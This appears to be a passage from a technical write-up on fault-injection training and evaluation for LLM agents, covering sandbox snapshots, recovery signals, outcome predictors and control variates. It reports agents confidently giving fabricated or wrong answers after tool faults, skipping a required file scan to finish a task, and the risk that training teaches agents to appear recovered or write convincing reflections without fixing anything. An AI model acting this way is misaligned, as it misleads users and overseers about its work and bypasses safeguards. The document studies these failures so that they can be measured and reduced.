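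Another option is to compare whole runs and measure the noise separately. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) scores a faulty run by how much of its final environment state matches that of a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs can also end differently, so it scores clean runs against each other in the same way. This corrects for the agent's inconsistency on average but doesn't reduce it the way a shared snapshot would.

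The trainer can also use the faulty continuations to compute a learnability score. In the example, p(1 − p) over whole faulty episodes is 0.24. If prefix luck is equally large with and without the fault, it accounts for 0.05 of this, and the other 0.19 comes from what happens after the fault. The trainer can estimate that 0.19 by computing k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)) for the three faulty continuations from each snapshot and averaging over the 12 snapshots. The standard error is about 0.05. The three continuations from a snapshot would also make a good training group, because they all face the same fault in the same situation.

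### What a snapshot costs

Saving a state takes little time compared with running a language model. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured six ways of saving and restoring a sandbox (an isolated environment for running an agent's commands) during software-engineering tasks. The table gives average times.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original files, re-run recorded actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
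| Incremental snapshots of a Firecracker virtual machine | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| Save running processes with CRIU, copy files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| CubeSandbox virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is much faster because it saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. This matters for methods that search over many possible actions and save the state at nearly every step, but measuring a fault takes far fewer snapshots. The example needs 12 saves and 72 restores, which take about 43 seconds in total with E2B. Its 1,800 calls would take roughly five GPU-hours at the earlier rate of about ten seconds per call. Even re-running the recorded actions would add only 17 minutes.

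BPO's own figures are similar. A snapshot took 0.04 seconds in WebShop, 0.14 in ALFWorld and 1.9 in SWE-bench Verified, where a rollout took about three minutes. Snapshots in SWE-bench Verified added 4.2% to the rollout time, but the run still matched GRPO's final performance in 48 hours, compared with 74 for GRPO.

Tools that hold a lot of data in memory are the exception. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying a running session of a commercial chip-design program through the disk took 86.5 seconds, so 72 copies would take 1.7 hours. Their system makes a copy in 1.03 seconds by letting the copies share memory until one of them changes part of it. It also runs without administrator rights, whereas DeltaBox requires a custom kernel module, which many shared clusters don't allow.

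### What a snapshot can miss

Branching assumes that the agent faces the same situation after a restore as when the state was saved. BPO's proofs rely on that assumption, but the paper doesn't test it. An environment consists of files on disk and programs in memory, and Dong and colleagues explain why a system has to save both at the same moment. If it restores only the files, a running program may still hold file contents that are no longer on disk. They note that two popular agent frameworks undo file changes with Git and leave running programs as they are. BPO describes its SWE-bench snapshots as copies of the file system, so any programs the agent had left running may have been lost or may not have matched the restored files.

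A restore error distorts the comparison most when it affects only one side. If the trainer uses the original episode as the clean run and restores the snapshot only for the faulty ones, anything the restore breaks will count as part of the fault's effect, so she should restore the snapshot for both. BPO mixes restored and unrestored runs, since it counts the backbone, which it never restored, as one of the siblings. Even with both sides restored, an error can make the agent fail everywhere and hide a real effect, so the trainer should also check that clean continuations succeed about as often as uninterrupted episodes. Canale and Soulis use a stricter check, which works because their environment is deterministic. They repeat every recorded action and accept the restored state only if each reply matches the original exactly.

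A snapshot that copies all of memory includes the state of any random-number generator, so a simulated customer might give the same "random" answers in every continuation. The trainer needs fresh random numbers for each pair to keep the pairs independent, but she may want the clean and faulty continuations within a pair to share them. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) branched seven ways from saved states in the survival game Craftax. At 85% of the branch points, all seven copies chose the same first action, and much of the difference in their results came from chance events in the game. Sharing the game's randomness across copies reduced that difference substantially. For tool faults, sharing randomness within a pair would lower W whenever the environment itself is unpredictable.

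Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes outside the sandbox. If the first continuation sends a real refund, the second will find the order already refunded. DeltaBox can safely repeat package downloads and requests to a language model, but Dong and colleagues say that changes to a remote database need help from the service itself, such as a transaction it can cancel. Outside clocks also keep running, so a login that was valid at the snapshot may have expired an hour later. The simplest solution is to simulate every service inside the sandbox, as the retail environments used for fault training already do.

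An agent that only searches and reads needs almost none of this, because its conversation log is a complete snapshot. This is why *Bridge Evidence* could work from logs alone.

### Faults that last the whole episode

Branching works best for a fault that occurs once, late in the episode. It can also handle a permanent tool outage if the trainer saves the state just before the agent first uses the affected tool and keeps that tool broken in every faulty continuation. The outage can't have affected anything before that point unless the agent's instructions mention it.

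Faults that occur at random throughout the episode leave almost no prefix to share. In the mildest Bench2Robust scenario, each call has a 40% chance of failing, so the first failure comes at the second or third call on average. Faults in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions are present from the start, so there is no prefix to share.

Branching at each failure separately and adding up the effects would usually give the wrong total. An agent may recover easily from one timeout but run out of steps after five. It may also handle the fifth better than the first because it has learned during the episode that the tool is unreliable. For these faults, running complete, independent episodes is still the straightforward way to measure the effect.

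Shorter continuations would save calls for any kind of fault, if the trainer could score an unfinished episode. *What Makes a Good Move?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for video games. It restored saved game states, tried each possible action four times, stopped each attempt after at most ten decisions, and used the points gained as the score. If continuations in the earlier example stopped ten calls after the fault and the variances stayed the same, the estimate would take 1,080 calls instead of 1,800. A refund task awards no points along the way, so the trainer would need another sign that the agent is recovering.

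## Do recovery signals within an episode give a better estimate than final success?

A refund task gives no intermediate rewards, but a trainer can still observe what the agent does after the refund call fails. Long before the episode ends, the agent may remark on the error, check whether any money moved or switch to another tool. The final result also depends on everything the agent does afterwards, and a signal measured closer to the fault excludes that later chance variation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the same correct action can earn different final returns in different rollouts, because one later mistake can turn a success into a failure.

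| Signal | How the trainer checks it | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notices the fault | A model reads the failed call, the reply and the agent's next message | One short model call |
| The agent restores a working state within a set number of calls | A program inspects the environment | Writing a check for each kind of fault |
| Milestones passed | A program looks for each intermediate result | Defining milestones for each task |
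| Share of tests passed | The task's own tests run on the unfinished work | Processor time, but no tokens |
| Rating of progress | A model reads the whole episode so far | One long model call |

For a refund call that timed out, a "working state" could mean that the agent has found out whether the refund went through and, if it didn't, has a tool that can send it. In software tasks, many tests already pass before the agent starts, so the trainer should count only those the agent is supposed to fix and treat any newly failing test as damage.

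A recovery signal can also come from a single action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) collected 191 partial episodes that contained a tool-call error and had two models take the next action in each. The model trained by reinforcement learning corrected the error 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the model before training. The difference is about three standard errors, and measuring it took 191 actions per model, about as many as in four 50-call episodes (not counting the episodes that supplied the errors). In the paper's example, the model had passed an argument that the tool didn't support. Correcting such a mistake in one step is easier than working around a service that is down.

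### Recovery that is easier to measure than success

Suppose a fault occurs at call 30 of 50, and the trainer judges ten calls later whether the agent has recovered. The agent recovers half the time and, once it has recovered, completes the task 40% of the time. If it never succeeds without recovering, its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If practice raises the recovery rate to 0.7, the pass rate rises to 0.28. The table uses the earlier power formula to show how many rollouts the trainer needs before and after practice to detect the change.

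| Measure | Before | After | Rollouts per arm | Calls per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within ten calls | 0.50 | 0.70 | 90 | 3,600 |
| Final success | 0.20 | 0.28 | 440 | 22,000 |

Measuring recovery takes about a sixth as many calls. Most of the saving comes from needing fewer rollouts, since stopping at call 40 shortens each one by only a fifth. (Starting every rollout from a snapshot just before the fault would make stopping early more valuable, because each continuation would then take 10 calls instead of 20.)

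The saving depends mainly on how hard the rest of the task is. Let r be the recovery rate and q the chance of success after recovery. For a small change in r, final success needs more rollouts than recovery by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - rq}{q(1 - r)}$$

With r at 0.5, this factor is 19 when q is 0.1, 4 when q is 0.4, and 1.2 when q is 0.9. A separate recovery signal therefore does little to improve the estimate when the agent nearly always finishes after recovering.

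A fault can also have a good recovery score and still be of little use for training. If the agent recovers half the time but succeeds in only 5% of the episodes where it recovers, its pass rate is 2.5%. If training rewards only final success, 82% of groups of eight episodes will produce no update, even if the agent recovered in some and not in others. To get more updates from such a fault, the trainer would have to reward recovery as well, or end the training episodes shortly after the fault.

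### Noticing a fault without recovering from it

The example assumes that the signal is accurate and that it leads to success as often after practice as before. Studies of agents facing injected faults give reason to doubt both, especially for signals based on what the agent writes.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured noticing and recovery separately in 1,920 trials with six models. A judging model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault. It judged that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so only 32 of the 58.8 percentage points for wrong values are above the false-alarm rate. The judge agreed reasonably well with a human coder (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is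 perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Noticing a fault was a poor guide to recovering from it. Models with a reasoning phase noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models without one and changed their plan 10.4 points more often, but there was no clear difference in how often they recovered. Ranking these models by noticing would give the opposite order from ranking them by replanning, and neither order would reflect recovery.

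Checking the environment is more objective, but a crude check can be very noisy. In the same study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Comparing a faulty run with one clean run would therefore count over a third of undamaged runs as failures to recover. Only a missing tool clearly lowered this agreement, to 39.9%. A better check would probably cover only what the fault affects, such as whether the order has exactly one refund.

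*When Tools Fail* (2026) gives examples of what agents do after noticing a fault. In one, the agent recognises that a tool is returning corrupted data but still calls a later tool that it should not use after such a failure. In another, an agent passes a corrupted sensor reading straight into a command that adjusts the temperature. The pipeline keeps running, so a milestone such as "temperature tool called" would count as progress.

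*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often this kind of false recovery occurs. The study built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine kinds of fault and ran four agents, for 2,100 faulted runs. Agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of the runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. The rate of confident wrong or unsupported answers was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data. In one such run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750, and nothing in its behaviour would have looked like a failure to recover.

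Retries were no better as a signal. On faults that never cleared, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once were right in 45.1% of runs, while those that repeated it three or more times were right in 10.9%. A score that counted retries as attempts at recovery would therefore be highest where agents did worst. Retrying didn't necessarily cause the failures, since the most persistent agents may have faced the hardest faults.

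Models are much less consistent as judges when they have to interpret behaviour than when they know the right answer. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort 216 runs into behavioural categories such as "retry loop" and "drift", the models agreed with each other on 67% of them (a kappa of 0.58). When the same models compared the final answers with the known correct ones, they agreed on 94% (a kappa of 0.91). Rating progress in the middle of an episode is closer to interpreting behaviour, so those ratings are probably less consistent too.

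Code can do some of this checking. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used a model to judge whether each answer was made up, and 39 of the 118 answers it rejected were correct. The later version uses code to check whether the values in an answer appear in any tool reply and whether totals match the rows retrieved. These checks would still accept the wrong revenue figure, because 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. A trainer can do better because she injected the fault and has the original reply, so she can test directly whether the agent's later actions rely on a value she changed.

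An agent can recover badly from a fault and still complete its task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading a report. If the scanner fails, the agent can find another scanner or skip the scan and upload the file anyway. Both routes deliver the report, so a recovery signal and a final-success check would each score them equally unless the trainer also tests whether the scan took place.

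### More rollouts don't remove bias

Suppose practice leaves true recovery at 0.5 but teaches the agent to look recovered in another 20% of rollouts. The signal rises from 0.5 to 0.7, as in the earlier example, while the pass rate stays at 0.2. With 90 rollouts per arm, the trainer would again detect an improvement 80% of the time, and more rollouts would make the trainer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

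The success rate after apparent recovery would fall from 0.4 to 0.29, showing that the recovery signal is misleading. But detecting that drop takes about 270 apparent recoveries per arm, or roughly 530 full episodes before practice and 380 after. Measuring final success directly takes about as many episodes, so for any single fault, checking the signal this way removes its advantage. The check is practical only if the trainer pools many faults that are likely to make the signal misleading in the same way.

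### Milestones and rare successes

The clearest analysis of this trade-off is *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024), which concerns measuring dangerous capabilities, not training. It examines two methods that Phuong and colleagues proposed for estimating solve rates so low that repeated attempts might produce no success.

The milestone method splits a task into stages, estimates the chance of passing each stage from a state where the earlier stages are complete, and multiplies the results. If a task has three equally long stages and the agent passes each one 20% of the time, the overall solve rate is 0.8%, and 100 complete attempts have a 45% chance of producing no success. With roughly the same compute, the trainer could make 100 attempts at each stage, and the variance of the estimate would be about ten times lower.

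The product is right only if every solution goes through the stages in the chosen order. If 40% of successful agents skip a milestone, perhaps by using a second refund tool without checking the status of the original refund, the method may miss them and estimate a solve rate that is 40% too low. Recovery from a fault is especially likely to cause this problem, because good recoveries often leave the planned route.

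In the expert best-of-N method, the model suggests several possible actions at each step and a human expert takes the first that would make progress. The method then lowers the model's estimated chance of success according to how much the expert helped. Choosing the i-th suggestion multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even choosing the first suggestion halves it. If the model's first suggestion were right at every step of a 50-step task, its estimated chance of success would be less than one in a quadrillion.

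Højmark and colleagues found that both methods reduce variance compared with repeating the task, but also introduce bias. The milestone method underestimated the true solve rate on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N underestimated it more severely on all of them. The agents tested were much weaker than current ones, but the bias comes from the formulas. A fault curriculum that used milestones would tend to classify recoverable faults as too hard when the agent recovers in a way the trainer didn't expect.

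### Rewarding the recovery itself

A recovery signal can serve as a reward as well as a score. The argument for using it as a reward is that final success gives recoveries very noisy credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that when a group contains both successes and failures, every recovery call in a failed episode gets negative credit, even if the call itself worked. In the main example, that happens to 60% of recoveries.

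Despite the noise, training on final success favours recovery on average. With a pass rate of 0.2, a successful episode gets an advantage of +2 and a failed one gets −0.5. Since 40% of recoveries end in success, their average advantage is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.5, while failures to recover always get −0.5. But because a single recovery can get either +2 or −0.5, it takes many episodes to average out the noise.

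*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) uses a denser reward, with separate weights for the agent's reflection on an error, its tool calls and its final answer. Early in training, when exact matches are rare, the reward also gives partial credit for output that resembles the reference. This reduces the number of groups in which all rewards are equal. The reward could also teach the agent to write a convincing reflection without fixing anything, since the text of a reflection is easier to improve than the state of a database. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) instead keeps ordinary GRPO training and adds a second process that intercepts execution errors and uses them for extra training on recovery.

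If a trainer does reward recovery, she should base the reward on the state of the environment, not on what the agent says about it. She can also withhold part of the reward until the episode succeeds, so that an agent that only appears to recover gets less reward than one that finishes the task. However, this makes the reward for recovery noisier again.

The theoretical case for dense rewards comes from Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, who compare them with outcome-only training and with a curriculum. In their model, a task has H steps, and $q_j$ is the chance of getting step j right when all the earlier steps were right. The chance of completing the first h steps is

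$$s_h = \prod_{j=1}^{h} q_j$$

If the only reward comes at the end, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $N s_H$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts and $s_H$ is the probability of getting all $H$ steps right. With 50 steps and a 95% chance of getting each one right, $s_H$ is 7.7%. At 90% per step it is 0.5%, so the trainer needs about 15 times as many rollouts for the same signal-to-noise ratio. The number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

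A curriculum avoids this by training on one step first and adding another only when the agent has nearly mastered the current one. Most rollouts then reach the step the agent is learning, and the required batch size grows only in proportion to H. Rewarding each correct step has the same effect, because the agent gets useful rewards up to the point where it usually fails. In this model, a curriculum with outcome-only rewards is about as efficient as dense rewards, and it doesn't need a check for every step.

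The result depends on the strong assumptions that each depth has its own parameters alongside one shared set, that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps, and that a single wrong step ruins the episode. The last assumption excludes recovery. The experiments also involved no tools. A 3-billion-parameter model solved chains of school mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. On chains of five, its accuracy rose from 3.6% to 9.8% with the curriculum and fell to 1.5% when it trained only on chains of five. The theory is a good reason to expect outcome-only training to struggle with long episodes, but it doesn't show that any particular recovery reward will help.

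*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) offers a different theory, which aims to predict how badly an agent recovers. It defines expected recovery regret as the gap between the agent's recovery and the best possible one, and relates this regret to an observable efficiency score. On four tool-use benchmarks, its predictions of normalised regret came within 0.05 of the values measured from repeated rollouts. That could be useful for choosing faults, but a good fit across models and types of disturbance doesn't show that the score can rank 500 individual faults.

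### Predicting the outcome from the first part

A trainer could let a statistical model learn which early behaviour leads to success instead of defining recovery in advance. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this to make benchmarks less expensive to run. It trains two sets of decision trees on finished runs by other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The inputs include counts of edits, errors and repeated actions, a compressed version of the text, and, where available, the overlap between the agent's work and a reference solution. After every step, both models estimate a probability. If either probability passes a threshold, the run stops and that model's prediction is used as the result.

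*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a similar rule with a learned representation of the episode. The table gives results at the thresholds each paper highlights.

| Method | Benchmark | Runs stopped early | Correct among those | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyEval | SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 95% | 26% |
| EarlyEval | Toolathlon | 28% | 97% | 23% |
| Divergent Paths | Tau2-Bench | 45% | 84% | 20% |
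| Divergent Paths | BFCLv3 | 37% | 90% | 16% |

Failure was usually easier to predict than success. On Toolathlon, EarlyEval's success model never reached its threshold, so every stopped run counted as a failure and every wrong prediction lowered an agent's measured pass rate. The average drop was only 0.9 percentage points, which hardly matters for a leaderboard but could matter a great deal for a fault that the agent survives 5% of the time. Runs that recover late probably look like failures until then, and stopping them would make it seem that the agent can't recover from the fault.

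A bigger problem is that these predictors may detect hard tasks rather than failing runs. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested this using repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. They computed AUC, which is 0.5 for a predictor no better than chance, both over all runs and within each task. The table covers about 80,000 software-engineering runs by three Llama models.

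| Information used | AUC over all runs | AUC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of the model's other attempts at the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last predictor doesn't use any information from the current run, yet it has by far the highest AUC over all runs. In the datasets where the researchers counted, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind that AUC are between different tasks or different models. The same flaw made a constant guess look good in the earlier work on judged difficulty.

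Published predictors did no better. On runs by a stronger coding model, EarlyEval's within-task AUC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 through the end of the run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.657 from the first 10% of a run and 0.773 from the complete run. But the 10% point can only be located once the run has finished, so using it as a checkpoint reveals the run's final length. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt this predictor, its AUC was 0.63 at the 25% point and 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of information.

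They also simulated stopping runs that looked likely to fail and using the saved tokens on other attempts. In their main test, this solved more tasks only when the predictor's within-task AUC at five turns was at least about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early predictors they tested had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

This weakness also affects a trainer scoring faults, though her goal is slightly different. If a predictor can't distinguish good from bad runs of the same task, its average over eight shortened runs will be close to what it would have predicted before any of the runs started. Prediction may work better in fault training, because many agents in those experiments are small and failures were easier to predict for weaker agents (the within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.5 for the two strongest). The calls just after a fault may also predict the outcome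 better than the first five turns of an ordinary run. None of these tests involved injected faults, so a predictor that starts from the fault would be worth testing.

### Correcting a biased signal with full episodes

A trainer can combine a biased signal with unbiased outcomes by using a *control variate*. She records the signal S in N rollouts and lets a random m of them continue to the end, which gives their final outcomes Y. The estimated pass rate is

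$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y}_m + \beta\,(\bar{S}_N - \bar{S}_m), \qquad \beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,S)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

Suppose 20% of the full episodes succeeded and 50% of them had a recovery, but the recovery rate over all N rollouts was 55%. The full episodes were slightly unlucky, so the estimate should be higher than 20%. In the main example β is 0.4, which gives 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.22. The estimate stays unbiased however misleading the signal is, provided that the full episodes are a random sample and β doesn't come from the same data. (Estimating β from the same episodes adds a small bias that shrinks as m grows.)

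Its variance is

$$\sigma_Y^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{m} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the outcome and ρ is its correlation with the signal. In the example, ρ² is 0.25. With 100 full episodes, recording the signal in 300 more lowers the standard error from 4.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

Those 300 shortened rollouts take 12,000 calls, enough to run 240 more full episodes, which would have given a standard error of 2.2 points. For a given number of calls, shortened rollouts improve the estimate only if ρ² is greater than the fraction of a full episode's calls that each one uses. Here ρ² is 0.25 and the fraction is 0.8, so they don't. A signal with a ρ² of 0.8 that took a tenth of an episode would halve the number of calls needed, but signals that early are rarely so informative.

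In the example, measuring recovery instead of final success reduces the number of rollouts by a factor of exactly 1/ρ². Recovery takes far fewer rollouts to measure because it is only loosely related to final success, which also makes it a weak predictor of final success.

The method is more attractive for evaluating text, where an automatic rating takes far less effort than a human one. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses control variates and automatic ratings to compare two models' answers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies a related method that uses human labels to correct a model's judgements of rankings. With agents, most of the expense is in generating the episode, and the trainer has to generate much of it before she can see the signal.

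She can still use full episodes to find out where the recovery signal fails to predict final success. Suppose she screens 500 faults with eight rollouts each, stops each rollout ten calls after a fault at call 30, and lets one random rollout per fault continue to the end. The continuations add 5,000 calls to the original 160,000, or about 3%. If the faults cover nine kinds of failure, she gets about 55 final outcomes for each kind, around half of them after an apparent recovery, which is enough to estimate each kind's success rate after recovery to within about 9 percentage points.

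If that rate is 40% for timeouts and 5% for truncated data, the agent is probably recovering from the timeouts and only appearing to recover from the truncated data. She can lower the scores for truncated data or write a stricter check. She shouldn't choose which rollouts to finish by how promising they look, because that would inflate the success rate. Faults that pass the screening then get ordinary training groups, whose final outcomes test the signal again without extra episodes.
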